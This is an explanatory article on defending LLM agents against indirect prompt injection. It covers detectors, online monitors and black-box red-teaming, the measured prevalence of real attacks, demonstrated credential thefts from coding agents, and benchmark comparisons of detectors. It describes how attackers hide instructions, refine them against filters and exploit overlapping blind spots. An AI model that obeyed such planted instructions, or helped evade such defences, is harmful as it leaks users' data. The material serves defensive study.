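# Red-teaming and online monitoring as defences for LLM agents: what black-box auditing can and cannot reveal

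## What are injection detection, online monitoring and black-box red-teaming?

Injection detection, online monitoring and black-box red-teaming are methods for protecting AI agents against people who hide instructions in the material those agents read. An agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task by calling tools, reading their outputs and choosing the next step. Agents read email, browse the web and edit code for their users, so much of the text they read comes from strangers. If a stranger plants a command in an email or on a web page, the agent may follow it against the user's wishes. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

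An injection detector is a program that screens content before the agent reads it and flags suspected injections. An online monitor watches a running agent's actions and can block an action, stop the task or escalate it to a person. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. A black-box red team can only choose the system's inputs and see its outputs. A company can adopt all of these without rebuilding the model, which matters most to companies that rent a model from the firm that trained it.

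### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents work in much the same way. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates text, which is either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool.

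OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, gives an example in which a user asks an email assistant for a summary of unread mail. The model requests the unread messages, and the harness fetches them and adds them to the prompt. One message comes from an attacker and contains text telling the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The harness adds this message just as it adds the others. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it outputs a request to the tool that sends mail, and the harness carries out that request too. The model may then write an ordinary summary, which gives the user no reason to suspect anything.

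The attacker's text also stays in the prompt after the model has first read it. As Bolin points out, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, until the conversation grows so long that the harness has to compress it. An instruction that arrives at the second step can therefore still affect the twentieth.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection is an older, similar problem in computer security. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and a carelessly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the same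 flaw, which is that data and instructions reach the model through one channel.

The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database distinguishes commands from stored values, but an LLM predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C thinks there is a good chance that this flaw, unlike those in ordinary confused deputies, will never be fully fixed.

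In Bolin's account, developers label every item in the initial prompt with a role, which is, in order of priority, system, developer, user or assistant. Tool outputs have their own label, and developers train models to use their content without obeying instructions in it. The question is whether these labels still have much effect once the model has processed the text.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this on several models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They took passages of web text, wrapped each one in every role's tags in turn, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to guess each token's role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only how the tags affected that activity. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Under the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's own reasoning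 an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with no tags and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label.

That detailed trace covers one conversation on one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across models in the case that matters for email. Text that sounds like a user's request still registers mainly as user text, even when it is tagged as tool output. A model can learn to refuse familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking, which leaves it vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

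Some researchers want to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. In an ordinary LLM, a word enters as the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data, so that the model receives the two in different forms from the start. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its original training, but it changes the model, so someone who only operates an email assistant has to add defences around the model instead.

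### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" predates most LLM agents. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed it on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), after Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Willison chose the name because the attack resembles SQL injection, and he hoped it could be fixed in a similar way, by passing instructions and data to the model as separate parameters. By April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the LLM architecture of the time.

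In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro studied two aims an attacker might have. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the application's task with another. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the application to reveal its standing instructions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) credits their paper and work by Branch and others from the same year as early studies of what people now call direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user typing into the application.

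Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that someone other than the user places in data an application is likely to retrieve. They described several ways to deliver these instructions. An attacker can leave the text on a public web page and wait, or email it to the target. The text can be invisible to a human reader, sit inside an image, or consist of a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The attacker needs no access to the application, and the person harmed is often its legitimate user.

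Jailbreaking is different from injection, but people confuse the terms often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate them. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's main user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. For example, a user jailbreaks the email assistant by talking it into writing a scam letter. A user carries out a direct injection by typing a message that makes the assistant print its confidential setup instructions. A stranger carries out an indirect injection by sending an email that makes the assistant forward a tax document, without the user doing anything wrong.

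Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. NIST notes that indirect injections can use jailbreaking techniques, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection when it works by impersonating a more trusted role. When choosing a defence, it helps to ask who wrote the hostile text and whom it harms, because banning abusive users, for example, does not stop an attacker who isn't a user.

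### Where each defence acts on the email

The detector sits between the mail tool and the model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a setup in which it screens every tool output before the agent's context receives it. If the detector flags the attacker's message, the deployment either drops the message or halts the task and asks a human, so the model never processes the hidden instruction. A typical detector is a small classifier, separate from the agent, that scores the text without information about what the agent would have done with it.

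The monitor acts later, when the model requests an action. If the detector has let the message through and the model requests an outgoing email with a tax document attached, a monitor that checks actions before the harness runs them can still hold the email back, on the grounds that the user asked for a summary, which requires no outgoing mail. Many monitors look at the trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls and tool outputs in one task, because a single call can look harmless without the request that preceded it. A monitor that reads this record an hour later can report the theft but can't prevent it.

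David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

A red team works outside the agent's loop, by staging attacks. Its members set up a test mailbox containing a fake tax document, plant hostile messages, ask the assistant for a summary and check whether it leaks the document. They can test the bare agent to measure its own resistance, or switch on the detector and monitor to measure how well the whole system holds up. Programs can also carry out the attacks. OpenAI trained an LLM to attack its own browser agent, and let it try out each injection on a simulator that returned the agent's full reasoning. This was not a black-box test, because OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders.

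### The basic measures

The figures in the right-hand column are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | The share of real injections that a detector flags | Of 100 messages with hidden instructions, the detector flags 80: 80% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless items that a detector flags | Of 1,000 ordinary messages, the detector flags 10: 1% |
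| Attack success rate | The share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal | In 200 attempts, the assistant forwards the document 3 times: 1.5% per attempt |
| Static attack | An attack from a fixed list written before the defence was chosen | The tester sends a message copied from a published collection |
| Adaptive attack | An attack revised repeatedly in response to how the defended system reacts | The detector flags the message, so the tester rewords it and tries again |
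| Black-box access | The tester can choose inputs and see outputs, and nothing else | The tester writes the messages, then sees the summary and any mail that was sent |

A true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every injection. Most detectors score each item, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless items, such as invoices and newsletters. Liu therefore compares detectors by the share of injections they catch when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless items.

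Even a 1% false-alarm rate can block many harmless tasks. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs, since one false alarm is enough to stop the task. Suppose an agent summarises 30 harmless emails, which the mail tool returns one at a time, and false alarms are independent. The detector would then block about 26% of such summaries (1 − 0.99³⁰).

Attack success rates are similarly easy to misread, because they depend on what the tester counts. The red team in the table succeeded in 1.5% of its attempts, but counted by scenario it succeeded in one out of one, because it did get the document out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in attacking agents and divides successful attacks by total attempts. The rate also depends on how success is defined. In most of the contest's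 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. By that standard, an attack would not count as successful if the assistant forwarded the tax document and then mentioned it in the summary, even though the document would have been leaked.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. Here the user is honest, and the attacker is neither the user nor the company that runs the assistant. Liu assumes that the attacker controls part of the data that a tool returns, such as the body of an email, a calendar entry or a product review, but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. NIST calls this capability resource control and distinguishes it from query access, the ability to query the model directly. The attacker in the example chooses the wording of one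 message but has no password to the mailbox. This threat model excludes attackers who tamper with a model's training data, which requires other defences.

Attackers also have different goals. Liu, following an earlier benchmark, divides these into three kinds: making the agent take a consequential action, such as forwarding a file; making it perform an unrelated task; and changing how it answers the user's own request. A message that made the assistant leave an urgent deadline out of the summary would be of the third kind, and it would not require any suspicious tool calls.

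Attackers differ more in what they can see than in what they control. Someone who sends one email to a stranger learns only whether it arrives. But if the stranger's assistant is sold to the public, the attacker can open an account, fill a mailbox and watch how the assistant reacts to successive drafts before sending anything to the victim. This gives an outsider the feedback that an adaptive attack needs, but no view of the model's internals. Some testers do get that view, or access to the developer's own documents.

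Experiments often give the attacker more than this. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants controlled a fixed portion of one data source, but they also read the whole preceding conversation, knew the exact tool call they had to provoke and saw which tools the agent had used so far. A real attacker would have to discover or guess most of that, so the organisers treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. However, participants could not send a second message that built on the agent's answer to the first, as an attacker could in a longer exchange.

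## Why defend agents with detection and testing when neither gives a guarantee?

Companies defend agents with detectors, monitors and red teams because they can use these with a model they cannot change, and because stopping some attacks is better than stopping none. OpenAI, which relies on such defences, wrote in December 2025 that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". A deterministic guarantee would be a promise that an attack fails every time, however the attacker words it. OpenAI instead aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

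### The case for detection and testing

A company that uses a closed commercial model still controls what the model reads and which of its requests the harness carries out. Some of Microsoft's customers got a defence of this sort by default in July 2026. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that the company's email security service would look for injections in messages and quarantine the messages it was most confident contained them.

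Detection also leaves a record. According to Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them*, Defender's detections appear in its investigation and reporting tools, so security staff can look up what arrived and who received it. But the protection covers only incoming email, so a hostile file, chat message or web page can still reach Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

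Another argument is speed, because an operator can add a newly reported attack to a filter within days, without waiting for a developer to train another model. Developers respond more slowly, but they can also change the model itself. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new class of successful injection, the company trains its browser agent against it and uses the record of the attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI can also imitate attacks that it sees outsiders using. A company that only rents the model can still improve the monitoring and other safeguards around it.

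Critics reply that such work does not address the cause. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, interviewed for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), said red-teaming could catch "obvious failures" without changing the underlying dynamic. Eriksen wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises safety. But catching obvious failures is very useful if most real attacks are obvious, so the case for these defences depends partly on what attackers actually do.

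### How common real attacks are

The largest count for the open web comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Reviewing the matches reduced 27,860 candidates to 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about ten injections per million addresses. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, and site operators themselves had placed four-fifths of the injections.

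Few of these were attempts to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to make AI systems produce useless output. Thousands more either told AI systems not to reuse a site's content or were meant to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an application's standing instructions.

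The injections were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. This supports the claim that simple filters can stop a large share of real attempts, but less strongly than it first appears, because the injections were found by searching for known phrases. That search misses injections with new wording, so the total is a lower bound and probably omits the better attacks.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI readers away, with a small number of crude attempts at data theft. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute counts, so the increase could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler also found live sites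 with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Common Crawl also leaves out private mailboxes, where someone attacking an email assistant would send the message, and pages behind a login.

Attacks on coding agents are rarer still, but more deliberate. On GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, anyone with an account can file a bug report, and the project's agents may read it while holding credentials to the project. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI systems. Two-thirds of these came from projects coordinating their own agents, and 43 were attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items searched.

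An average like that offers little reassurance to a well-known project, because 19 of the 43 attacks targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine included the names of the victim agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied how the project used its agent. The most common goal was stealing credentials.

Rates also depend heavily on what researchers count as an injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés from a hiring platform. Over 90% of the injected passages contained no instructions. They were mostly things like extra skills typed in white on a white page, which a keyword search would also pick up. If only passages with instructions count as injections, the rate falls to roughly one résumé in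 a thousand or fewer.

### What vendors' detection figures count

Security companies publish much higher numbers because they count alarms. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), an online essay by SmarterArticles, repeats Check Point's figure that detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, Check Point's page advertising the underlying report, makes the stronger claim in its headline that the injections themselves rose fivefold.

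The original figure, from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, is narrower. It is the median rate at which the company's systems detected long malicious payloads, which rose to nearly 1% of observed prompts in May while the rate for short payloads stayed broadly stable. Check Point Research uses length as a proxy for indirect injection because agents now take in whole web pages and documents. The proxy is reasonable, but users can also paste in long jailbreaks, and a change in the detector or a new sort of harmless document could raise the rate. The researchers wrote only that the pattern was "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat.

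Alerts meant to catch prompt injection can surge for other reasons, as Microsoft (2026) found. Its researchers had written a rule to find invisible characters in email, which can be used to hide an injection. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. When the researchers read a sample, they found no instructions to an AI assistant. A phishing campaign was inserting the characters into words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words.

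Even a classifier that reads the text produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are this rare. In the GitHub study, human reviewers checked 1,019 items that an LLM had labelled as attacks and confirmed 32. Detection counts are therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but without that investigation they are weak evidence of how many people are attacking agents.

### Two demonstrated thefts

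Rare attacks can still do serious harm. Hive Security, a security blog, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot discovered in June 2025. It let an outsider extract data from a user's account without the user clicking on anything.

The other case concerns Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. SmarterArticles recounts that Rein Daelman of Aikido Security sent the project a bug report containing hidden instructions. The project used an agent to process such reports, and the agent leaked the project's access keys, including tokens for Google Cloud. Google fixed the problem within four days.

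Researchers carried out both thefts as demonstrations, so neither shows how often criminals succeed. The Gemini CLI case does show what testing can achieve, because an outsider found a serious flaw and the developer fixed it quickly. Others kept trying, and a report filed with the same project in July 2026 contained instructions for one of its agents to copy out an access token. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 GitHub attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

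### Designing the system so that untrusted text cannot choose actions

The main alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and to build the system so that this does little damage. In one such design, a planning model sees only the user's request and fixes the sequence of tool calls before the system reads any email. A separate model with no tools then reads the messages and returns text, which ordinary software puts into the summary. A hostile email can still distort the summary, but even if nothing detects it, it can't make the assistant forward a tax document, because the plan contains no step that sends anything.

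This design makes the agent less flexible. A user can no longer tell the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email asks, since the right actions would then depend on the email. An agent repairing a program has a similar problem, because it has to read an error message before it can choose its next step. People use agents largely for tasks where nobody can write out the steps beforehand, and this design restricts those tasks most.

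Simon Willison proposed a simpler rule of thumb in June 2025, which is that no single agent should be able to read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks this route to data theft. An email assistant needs the private data, and strangers write much of its input, so in practice it has to lose the ability to send, which means it can summarise the inbox but not reply. In the logged-out mode of OpenAI's browser, the agent instead works without the user's accounts, so it cannot read the inbox at all.

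On a narrow task, separation can work better than filtering with little loss of usefulness. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested defences for an AI résumé screener on synthetic résumés, counting an attack as successful only if it changed the screening outcome. Channel separation, which keeps the applicant's text apart from the screener's instructions, reduced the measured attack success rate to zero. With all the filters but no channel separation, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded. A screener only has to return a judgement, though, so this result is weak evidence about an agent that must act on what it reads.

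Even a small restriction can break something useful. Stripping hidden comments from GitHub text before the agents read it stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay, but it would also have disabled the hidden markers that 178 projects used to coordinate their own agents.

Designers can also draw a boundary in the wrong place. SmarterArticles describes how Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits tested agents that could run certain "safe" commands without asking anyone, and got them to run arbitrary code by changing the options passed to those commands. A company that chooses security by design therefore still needs a red team to test whether its boundaries hold. Detection makes most sense for the remaining tasks, where the agent's next action has to depend on what a stranger wrote.

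### When layers multiply and when they don't

Most companies that use detection combine several defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks (0.10 × 0.10) get past both and reach the agent.

Independence here means that getting past the first filter tells you nothing about an attack's chances against the second. That often fails. Two filters trained on the same published attacks are likely to have the same blind spots, and in the worst case the 100 attacks that pass the first are exactly those that the second misses. All 100 then reach the agent, and the combined miss rate is still 10%. The general rule is:

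P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second filter misses half of what the first lets through, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, not the 1% that independence would give. Multiplying the two published miss rates is therefore wrong unless someone has tested the second filter on the attacks that passed the first. An adaptive attacker searches for attacks that both filters miss.

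A second filter can also add false alarms. If each filter flags 1% of harmless items and either can block an item, together they block between 1% and 2% of them. When both filters miss the same attacks, the second may block more harmless work while adding almost no protection.

Layers are more likely to fail separately when they use different evidence. In Microsoft's phishing example, layers that did not depend on spotting the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the messages, using signals such as the sender's reputation and the links. Much of that evidence existed only because the campaign was enormous, and an attacker who sends a single email from an ordinary account leaves less of it. For agents, it is natural to pair a detector with a monitor, because wording that gets past the detector does not make an unrequested transfer of a tax document look normal to the monitor.

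The boldest claim for these defences rests on a pairing of this kind. It appears in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a mid-2026 news report by The Decoder on a model from Anthropic. OpenAI had written in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, took much the same view for Google in April. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios when the product ran with two added layers, in effect an injection detector and an online monitor. It adds that an attacker has to beat both layers "independently", but how often one attack can do so depends on how much the layers' blind spots overlap.

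## How do injection detectors work, and how many injections do they catch?

Some injection detectors use only the text that a tool returns, while others also use the user's request, the model's internal activity, or a test of how a model behaves after reading the text. In October 2026 Liu compared fifteen detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless items. The one that did best on agents' tool outputs caught 82% of the injections in one set of simulated tasks and all of them in another, but only 38% in a third test made of emails, tables and programming answers. Much of this variation comes from each detector's training data.

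### Small text classifiers

The detector that needs the least compute is a small language model trained to classify text as harmless or injected. It splits a tool output into tokens, and a network called an encoder processes them together to produce a list of numbers that represents the passage. A final layer turns this list into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the output if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such detector, Meta's first Prompt Guard, which has only 86 million parameters, so it is practical to run on everything the agent reads.

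Many of these classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time. According to Prompt Guard's documentation, operators should split longer inputs and use the highest score of any piece. Other detectors cut off the end of longer inputs, so they never score an instruction near the bottom of a long email.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) describe in unusual detail how they trained such a classifier, now called PIGuard. They gathered 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections from 20 public datasets. The collection had few examples of some formats that attackers use, such as spreadsheet files, so they used another model to write extra injections in 17 formats. They then trained the classifier to give injections high scores and harmless samples low ones.

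A classifier trained like this can learn to treat words that are common in published attacks, such as "ignore", as signs of an attack. One leading detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words of this kind and tested four open-source detectors on them. None classified more than 60% of them correctly, and random guessing would get 50%. To reduce the problem in their own detector, they ran it on each token in its vocabulary separately to find the ones it flagged. They then generated about 1,000 harmless samples containing those tokens and added them to the training data.

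### Language models as judges

An operator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an injection, which requires no training. In the simplest version, the model is given the text but not the user's request. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested this version in *DataSentinel* with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and it flagged between 89% and 100% of harmless samples, depending on the type of text. Ordinary writing contains many instructions, and without the user's request the model has little basis for distinguishing them from injected ones.

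If the judge also sees the user's request, the operator can ask the narrower question of whether the text tries to make the assistant do anything the user did not ask for. The judges in Liu's comparison answered a similar yes-or-no question and were told not to flag ordinary requests between people. Liu used the model's relative probability of answering yes as a score, so an operator can set a threshold.

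Larger models can do much better. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompted general-purpose models to find an injection and copy out its text, which ordinary software then deleted. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with places to plant attacks. As the detector, GPT-4.1 flagged 0.56% of harmless outputs and missed 0.13% of injected ones. But when the same model acted as the agent without a defence, at least one of four attacks succeeded in 55% of cases.

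A judge model's accuracy depends heavily on its size. The smallest model that Shi and colleagues tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of harmless outputs. With its reasoning mode on, it instead missed 76% of injections. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors of either kind. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

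Deleting only the injected passage also lets the agent complete more of the user's tasks than dropping the whole output does. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the agent completed 72% of the user's tasks under attack without carrying out the attacker's task, up from 64% with no defence. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by contrast, a standard detector cut task completion under attack from 61% to 32%. The agent can't complete every task under either approach, because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information it needs, such as the text of the bill it has to pay.

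A judge's accuracy also depends on how the operator words the prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with four prompts, each on the same 10,054 items.

| Prompt given to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to classify the text | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
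| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Part of this is the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, since the security-analyst prompt made the model more likely to flag any text, harmful or not. It flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which makes it useless for an email assistant. But a change of wording can also reduce both kinds of error. The prompt that named indirect injection caught twice as many injections as the plain prompt and raised fewer false alarms.

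This makes published figures for judges hard to compare. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed 0.23% of AgentDojo injections. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a different prompt and a similar set of attacks, and estimated that the same model missed at least a fifth. An operator who changes the prompt therefore has to measure both error rates again.

### Classifiers that read internal activity

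Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, a detector based on the idea that activations reflect the model's current task. TaskTracker records the activations at the last token twice, first when the model has read only the user's request and again when it has also read the outside text, and subtracts the first set from the second. A new instruction in an email should change the model's task more than plain information, which should change it very little. A linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the difference by a weight and adds up the results, decides whether the difference looks like a new task.

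Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on encyclopaedia passages, some with harmless instructions inserted. They reserved jailbreaks and malicious instructions for testing. On six models, the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen item with an injection scores higher than a randomly chosen one without an injection, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

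This detector doesn't have to distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones, because outside text should not give the model any tasks. It requires white-box access to the model's activations, so a company renting a closed model cannot use it on that model. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the agent and reading its activations instead, but these would show how the smaller model responds to the text rather than how the agent does.

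### A hidden test instruction

Another method, known-answer detection, checks whether a model obeys instructions in the tool output. The operator gives a separate model a random string, tells it to repeat the string and ignore any text that follows, and then adds the tool output. The model should repeat the string if the tool output is harmless. If the model follows an injected instruction instead, the string is missing from its answer and the detector flags the tool output. The string is secret, so the attacker can't simply include it in the injected text.

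An ordinary model resists some injections and still repeats the string, so the detector misses them. Liu, Jia and colleagues built a detector called DataSentinel and trained its model to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between two steps. In the first, an algorithm searches for injected text that takes over the application's model while the detection model still repeats the string. In the second, the developers train the detection model to stop repeating the string when it reads that text, but to keep repeating it on clean text. They repeated the cycle three times.

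In its developers' tests, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of harmless samples for any type of task and missed at most 7% of injections, while adding about 10% to the processing time. These tests used short language tasks, such as correcting grammar or spotting spam. When Shi and colleagues ran DataSentinel on AgentDojo's tool outputs, it still raised almost no false alarms but missed 49% of injections. It also works less well when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. For example, an attacker can make a spam filter misclassify a message by adding misleading information to it, without giving the filter a new instruction.

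### A second run without the user's request

MELON, the defence that Zhu and colleagues developed, compares what the agent does with what it would do if it had never seen the user's request. Normally an agent's next action depends on that request. After a successful injection, it depends mostly on the attacker's text, which they express as:

P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool outputs) ≈ P(next action | tool outputs)

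After each tool output, MELON runs the model a second time on everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt. This prompt asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds. The model should make no tool calls in this second run if the outputs are harmless, but if a message tells the assistant to forward a tax document, the model should request that transfer. MELON turns each requested tool call into a short description and raises an alarm if the description of a call in the real run is very similar to that of any call from the second run. It also checks against calls from earlier second runs, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's.

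MELON does not flag injections that the agent resists, because the real run then contains no matching call. It can only check for an injection once the agent proposes an action, so it is partly an online monitor.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average attack success rate across four types of attack from 16% to 0.24%. It roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks with it, down from 80% without it. MELON raised false alarms on nine tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks. They may be right, but the alarms still prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

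The method compares only tool calls, so it can also miss attacks that work through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed, and 73% were of this kind.

The full title of their paper calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers an extended version that makes many second runs with different neutral prompts and averages the similarity scores. If n runs make independent errors, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where μ is the average score on harmless actions and θ is the alarm threshold. With 100 runs, an average of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. A similar formula limits the chance of missing an attack. But all the runs use the same model to read the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

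### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

All these developers tested their own methods on data they chose, so their results are little help to a company choosing a detector. Liu's study is more useful because it tested fifteen trained detectors, released between 2023 and 2026, and two judges on the same items.

AgentDojo provides a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks. To get tool outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu ran these calls in an environment without attacks and recorded the 339 outputs. No language model took part, so the runs could not deviate from the correct sequence. Liu then put attacks in every place where AgentDojo lets an outsider write, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. With three types of attack, this gave 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones.

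Liu had to compare the two versions because a simpler method, searching the outputs for the exact text of each attack, had failed. AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. Correct detections of that attack would then have been counted as false alarms.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added some to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. This gave 584 injected outputs. The third, BIPIA, inserts instructions into emails, tables and programming answers, and supplied 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected items.

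In the table below, the three detection-rate columns use the threshold that flags 1% of each benchmark's harmless items. The last two columns show the share of harmless tasks that a detector would block if the operator left it at its default threshold.

| Detector | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
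| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | not reported | 9.0% |
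| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | not reported | 9.6% |

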